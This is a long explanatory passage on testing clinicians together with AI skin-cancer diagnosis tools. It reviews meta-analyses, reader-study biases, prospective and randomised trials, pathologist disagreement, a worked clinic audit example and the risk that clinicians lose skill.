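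A fair consent conversation would therefore cover how long each option takes and how many cancers it misses. In the invented service above, patients could hear that DERM would clear about 400 of every 1,000 people, that three of those 400 would have a cancer, and that a second read would probably find two of the three. Patients who decline DERM, or don't believe its result, also need a way to reach a dermatologist. NICE's lay members expected some people to return to their GP after an AI discharge, and each visit would use up some of the time the discharge had saved.

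## Testing clinicians and AI together

Most of the evidence on DERM is about the system's own accuracy. A hospital that gives a model to its clinicians also needs to know whether they make better decisions with it, and it can't infer that from the model's accuracy. The AIs in Maron's and Küper's experiments were about equally accurate, but Maron's dermatologists benefited far more from theirs.

Few researchers test clinicians and AI together. Allen and colleagues found that 3 of 37 papers on AI for melanoma diagnosis published in 2019 compared dermatologists with and without AI, and 3 of 93 in 2023. Over the same period, the share that only compared AI tools with each other rose from 51% to 71%.

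A proper test has to establish what the clinician would have decided without the AI, what the clinician decided with it, and what the lesion was. Every study design measures at least one of these imperfectly.

### The pooled result

*Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Krakowski and colleagues, found 12 studies of clinicians diagnosing skin cancer with and without AI, and pooled 10 of them. With AI, clinicians' sensitivity rose from 74.8% to 81.1% and their specificity from 81.5% to 86.1%. In a clinic that sees 50 cancers among 1,000 lesions, clinicians using AI would recognise about 3 more cancers and raise 44 fewer false alarms.

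| Clinicians | Studies | Sensitivity alone | Sensitivity with AI | Specificity alone | Specificity with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists | 7 | 81.8% | 86.5% | 79.2% | 87.2% |
| Residents and interns | 6 | 77.8% | 85.4% | 80.1% | 87.6% |
| Other clinicians and students | 4 | 66.3% | 79.3% | 70.1% | 80.9% |

The least specialised group improved most with AI, performing about as well as dermatologists without it. But that group mixes GPs, nurse practitioners and medical students, and only four studies included it. The result supports trying AI in primary care, but it doesn't show that a GP using AI can replace a dermatologist.

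The gain also depended on the task. Sensitivity and specificity both improved when readers had to name the lesion. When they only had to call it benign or malignant, sensitivity rose by 11 percentage points, but specificity rose only slightly, from 78.4% to 79.6%.

The search ended in November 2022, so the models are now old. Eight of the 12 studies were experiments outside the clinic, mostly with stored images.

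### What stored images leave out

In many reader studies, half the images show cancers. The proportion can vary widely even among real patients. In the trial by Menzies, Sinz and colleagues, 84 of the 172 lesions in the diagnostic part were malignant, compared with 18 of the 5,696 in the management part (Belli, 2023). Removing 5% of the harmless lesions would mean about 4 unnecessary removals in the diagnostic part and 284 in the management part. A reader study with a high proportion of cancers can therefore make a tool that raises suspicion look much better than it would in routine checks of people with many moles.

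Readers may also learn the mix of diagnoses in a test. In one of the reader studies by Yan and colleagues, every batch of ten images contained two melanomas, three nevi and one example each of five other diagnoses. Anyone who completed several batches could have noticed the pattern.

Half the studies that Krakowski and colleagues found gave clinicians no clinical information, and few provided both a history and a dermoscopic image. Withholding information that clinicians normally have lowers their unaided accuracy and leaves more room for the AI to help. *Clinical Utility of a Digital Dermoscopy Image-Based Artificial Intelligence Device* shows how much the AI's apparent benefit depends on the baseline. The dermatologists' sensitivity was 63.4% with ordinary photographs, 78.8% with dermoscopic images and 86.1% with dermoscopic images plus the AI's output. Two-thirds of the total rise of almost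 23 points came from dermoscopy, which dermatologists already use.

Another problem is that clinicians who diagnose a lesion again after seeing a prediction also get a second look at it. *Augmented Intelligence in Diagnosing Skin Lesions Suspected of Skin Neoplasms and Onychomycosis* (Kim, 2022) reports results from a control group for the Korean trainees whose accuracy rose by 11.8 percentage points after they saw an algorithm's suggestions. Trainees in the control group reviewed their own photographs again without suggestions, and their accuracy rose by 5.7 points, from 46.1% to 51.8%. That rise could be due to chance, but if it was real, about half of the AI's apparent benefit came from looking again.

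Readers of stored images also face no consequences, such as a lawsuit over a missed melanoma or a patient asking why they changed their mind. The dermatologists in PROVE-AI had real patients, but their choices after seeing the score were hypothetical. It is unclear which way this skews the results, because clinicians deciding for a real patient might be more willing to follow a warning but less willing to accept a reassurance.

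The evidence also focuses more on melanoma than on other skin cancers. *How is Artificial Intelligence Transforming the Skin Cancer Screening Pathway?*, a 2026 review of 37 earlier reviews, found that 15 dealt only with melanoma and three only with non-melanoma skin cancers, which make up more than 80% of skin cancer diagnoses.

### Real patients, but separate answers

A prospective study collects its data as patients arrive, so its lesions and photographs come from a working clinic, but the clinicians don't necessarily use the AI. Menzies et al. and Heinlein et al. each compared clinicians' diagnoses with an AI's, so the clinicians had no AI advice to follow or override.

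Such comparisons can show where an AI might help. In Heinlein's study, at least one of ADAE and the dermatologist recognised 623 of the 653 melanomas (95.4%), and at least one correctly cleared 833 of the 918 other lesions (90.7%). Heinlein and colleagues conclude that the combination could do better than either alone. But no simple rule achieves both figures. If a clinic treated a lesion as melanoma whenever either of them did, sensitivity would be 95.4% but specificity only 59.4%, because both were right on just 545 of the other lesions. To reach a specificity of 90.7% as well, the dermatologist would have to know which was right every time they disagreed.

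Heinlein's team included only lesions that dermatologists removed, so the study can't show whether ADAE would have caught melanomas that the dermatologists had dismissed. *Prospective Evidence on Artificial Intelligence−Assisted Melanoma Diagnostics* found the same problem in 9 of its 11 studies, which had preselected patients with suspicious, pigmented or mole-like lesions. Its pooled results were almost the same for AI (sensitivity 80.9%, specificity 75.6%) and dermatologists (78.6% and 75.3%), but they don't measure how accurate the two would be together.

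### Dermatologists who could change their minds

*Assessment of Diagnostic Performance of Dermatologists Cooperating With a Convolutional Neural Network* (Winkler, Blum and colleagues, 2023) was the only study in that review with results for dermatologists using AI. In this study, mentioned earlier, dermatologists recorded an estimate and a plan before seeing a CNN's score, and unnecessary removals of benign nevi fell by 19.2%. Between October 2020 and October 2021, 22 dermatologists at two centres examined patients and picked out 228 suspicious lesions. The published percentages correspond to these counts.

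| | Dermatologists alone | CNN alone | Dermatologists with CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanomas recognised (of 38) | 32 | 31 | 38 |
| Nevi recognised (of 190) | 137 | 169 | 159 |
| All correct (of 228) | 169 | 200 | 197 |

The CNN alone was right slightly more often than the dermatologists were with its help, but it missed seven melanomas and they missed none. Unless both initially missed some of the same melanomas, the dermatologists must have changed their diagnosis on all six that only the CNN recognised and kept it on all seven that only they recognised. That is far better judgement than Maron's dermatologists showed with stored images, and seeing the patient may have helped.

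Another clinic may not do as well. With only 38 melanomas, the true sensitivity could be as low as about 91%. No control group looked at the lesions again without the CNN's scores. Pathologists examined only 125 of the lesions, and the investigators relied on follow-up and expert consensus for the rest. After seeing the CNN's scores, the dermatologists planned to remove 84 nevi, down from 104. Those 84 nevi and the 38 melanomas add up to 122 lesions, close to the 125 that pathologists examined, so pathologists probably never saw most of the 20 nevi that the dermatologists decided to leave in place.

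The review gives the assisted dermatologists' sensitivity as 91.9% instead of 100%. No whole number of melanomas out of 38 produces 91.9%, and *Artificial intelligence vs. dermoscopy for malignancy risk stratification of pigmented skin lesions* also reports 100%, so 100% is probably right.

### What randomisation adds

People who choose to use a tool may already differ from those who don't. MDedge's *AI Skin Cancer Apps* describes a Dutch study of insurance claims from 18,960 users of the SkinVision app and 56,880 non-users. Users had more diagnoses of skin cancer and precancer, but also more diagnoses of benign growths. The app might have found extra cancers, or people with worrying skin might have been more likely to download it. The researchers then ran a randomised trial, the SPOT-study, to investigate further.

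The main randomised evidence on clinicians comes from Han, Kim and colleagues' *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Diagnosis of Skin Neoplasms* (2022). They randomly assigned 576 suspicious cases at a hospital in Seoul to assessment with or without an algorithm. Four interns with almost no dermatology experience and four first-year dermatology residents made the diagnoses.

The trainee doctors were right in 53.9% of cases with the AI and 43.8% without it. All of that gain came from the interns, who were right 54.7% of the time with the AI and 30.7% without. Judging from the totals, the residents were right about 53% of the time with it and 56% without, a difference that could be due to chance. When the AI's top three suggestions were all wrong, the trainees' accuracy fell by 12.2%, so they made some mistakes by following it.

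This trial came closer to clinical practice than most reader studies. The patients had 83 conditions, including 30 that the algorithm was not trained to recognize. But the doctors could not use dermoscopy, and they knew when they had the AI's help, which might have affected how hard they tried. The same eight doctors also seem to have seen patients in both groups, so anything they learned from using the AI could have improved their unaided diagnoses.

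The trial measured diagnoses, not harm to patients. A trial of missed melanomas would need to be much larger. Suppose clinicians miss 10% of melanomas without AI and 5% with it. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the usual formula gives:

Melanomas per group = 7.84 × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.95) ÷ (0.10 − 0.05)² = 431

If 5% of the lesions are melanomas, each group would need about 8,600 lesions. This may be one reason researchers often measure accuracy on sets with a higher proportion of cancers.

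Marchetti and colleagues ended PROVE-AI by calling for randomised trials to test the effect of giving dermatologists ADAE's results. Much of the work published in 2025 and 2026 addresses other questions. Chanda's eye-tracking experiment used stored images, and Anriot and colleagues tested physicians and models separately. *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* followed real NHS referrals but had no comparison group without AI.

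Lutton (2026) describes a randomised study in which members of the public looked at photographs of skin problems. They named the condition correctly 7.9% of the time when they searched the web, 22.8% with an AI's predictions, and 36.2% with predictions from panels of dermatologists. The AI did not improve participants' understanding of what to do next. Clinicians know far more about next steps, but a trial of clinicians should still measure their plans as well as their diagnoses.

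### When pathologists disagree about who was right

All these studies depend on a reference diagnosis for each lesion, and some of those diagnoses are uncertain. In *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists’ diagnosis of melanoma*, eight expert pathologists independently examined 792 lesions that dermatologists at German hospitals had suspected of being melanoma. They classified each as invasive melanoma, non-invasive melanoma (still confined to the top layer of skin), nevus, or something else. All eight agreed on 53.5% of the lesions. Of the 73 that the panel finally classified as non-invasive melanoma, all eight agreed on only ten.

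The panel's diagnosis differed from the local pathologist's in 118 cases (14.9%). Many of these disagreements were about the type of melanoma, but at least 56 lesions (7%) changed from melanoma to something else or the reverse. The dermatologists' apparent error rate was 27.9% when measured against the local pathologists' diagnoses and 33.3% when measured against the panel's.

In Heinlein's study, which relied on local pathologists, the dermatologists were right in 236 disagreements with ADAE and ADAE was right in 217. If a panel reversed ten of those 453 diagnoses in ADAE's favour, ADAE would be ahead. A panel might equally widen the dermatologists' lead, because the expert pathologists removed the label "melanoma" more often than they added it, and ADAE had called the lesion a melanoma in most of the disagreements.

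Even with a panel, the diagnosis can remain uncertain. In 72 cases, fewer than five of the eight pathologists agreed on a diagnosis, and the most experienced one decided. A practical compromise for a clinic is to have a second pathologist examine lesions on which the clinician and the AI disagreed, at least when the first pathologist reports a thin or non-invasive melanoma. Neither pathologist should see the AI's output before making a diagnosis, because it may influence the diagnosis against which the AI is tested.

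### What a clinic should record

A clinic can't run a large trial, but it can check how its own clinicians use a tool. For each lesion, it needs at least:

- **The first judgement.** The clinician enters a diagnosis and a plan before seeing the AI's output. In the Korean studies, the investigators excluded cases in which the doctor had not recorded the diagnosis promptly, and in the first of them they counted anything over 24 hours after the visit as too late.
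- **The AI's output and version.** The record should include the score, the threshold and any refusal to assess the image. One study of DERM in the review of prospective evidence had to report two versions separately because of an update partway through.
- **The final decision.** This means the plan as well as the diagnosis.
- **The reason for any override.** A short list will do, such as history, touch, a poor image, a type of lesion the model handles badly, or a named feature. The clinic can later check which reasons tended to be right.
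- **The outcome.** This is histopathology if the clinician removed the lesion, and a follow-up result if not.

Suppose a clinic audits 200 lesions this way. The clinician's first plan and the AI's output agree on 150 of them, where both are right on 138 and both are wrong on 12. The table shows the 50 on which they disagree.

| First plan | AI output | What the lesion was | Clinician switched | Clinician overrode the AI |
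|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave | Suspicious | Cancer (8) | 6: cancer found | 2: cancer missed |
| Leave | Suspicious | Benign (14) | 6: unnecessary biopsy | 8: biopsy avoided |
| Biopsy | Benign | Benign (22) | 12: biopsy avoided | 10: unnecessary biopsy |
| Biopsy | Benign | Cancer (6) | 2: cancer missed | 4: cancer found |

The clinicians switched 26 times; 18 switches helped and eight did harm, so the number of correct decisions rose from 158 to 168. Overall, they found four more cancers and did six fewer unnecessary biopsies. This is encouraging, but a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in 13 if switches were equally likely to help or harm. The clinic should continue the audit before drawing a firm conclusion.

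The audit would get a very different answer if it counted only biopsied lesions. Of the 26 switches, 12 ended in a biopsy, six helpful and six harmful, so the AI would seem to have made no difference. The audit would miss the 12 biopsies that the AI had helped patients avoid and the two cancers that clinicians had correctly suspected and then left in place. It therefore needs to follow up patients whose lesions are left in place, or at least a random sample of them.

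The clinicians in this audit overrode the AI in 24 of the 50 disagreements, or 48%. A lower override rate would not by itself show that clinicians made better decisions with the AI. Suppose they overrode it in only five of the 50 disagreements, or 10%. If the AI was right in 30 of the 50, they would make between 5 and 15 more correct decisions than they would have made alone. If it was right in only 15, they would make between 15 and 25 fewer.

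An override rate can also be low because clinicians look at the AI's output before entering their "first" judgement, so few disagreements are recorded. It can also look low if it is calculated as a share of all lesions rather than of disagreements. The 24 overrides are 48% of the disagreements but only 12% of all the lesions.

### Whether clinicians lose skill

An AI tool could improve clinicians' decisions today and still weaken the skills they need when it is wrong or unavailable. To measure this, researchers would have to test clinicians without AI before they started using it and again months or years later, ideally alongside clinicians who had never used it. The skin cancer experiments described so far compare diagnoses with and without AI over a short period, so they can't show whether long use makes unaided diagnosis worse or better.

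Dermatology has opinion surveys instead. Sengupta, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *How Indian Dermatologists are Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Practice*, note that earlier surveys asked dermatologists about loss of skill as a perceived threat. They surveyed 377 Indian dermatologists and found that about half used AI, but mostly general chatbots for tasks such as summarising research. Many of these users may therefore have had little exposure to AI that could affect how well they read a lesion.

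The evidence from radiology is at most suggestive that using AI weakens clinicians' unaided skills. The radiologists came to reject fewer of their tool's findings, but they may or may not have become worse at reading scans alone. The breast-screening readers missed more cancers when the AI didn't mark them, but this showed automation bias, which could happen on a clinician's first day with a tool.

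Trainees who use AI may never learn to diagnose without it. With AI, the interns in Seoul were about as accurate as the dermatology residents, but without it they were right less than a third of the time. A supervisor who saw only their assisted diagnoses could easily overestimate what they knew. The physicians and researchers who tested PanDerm in Lyon consider it crucial to keep training primary care physicians to recognise skin lesions, especially cancers (Managed Healthcare Executive, 2026).

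The audit record can give an early warning that clinicians' unaided accuracy is falling, because it includes their first judgements, made before they see the AI's output. In the invented clinic, 158 of 200 first judgements (79%) were correct. If that fell to 70% the following year with a similar mix of lesions, the clinic should investigate. The clinicians might have lost skill, or they might be taking less care over a first answer they know they can revise. Occasionally testing them on stored cases, without showing them any AI output afterwards, would help to distinguish the two.
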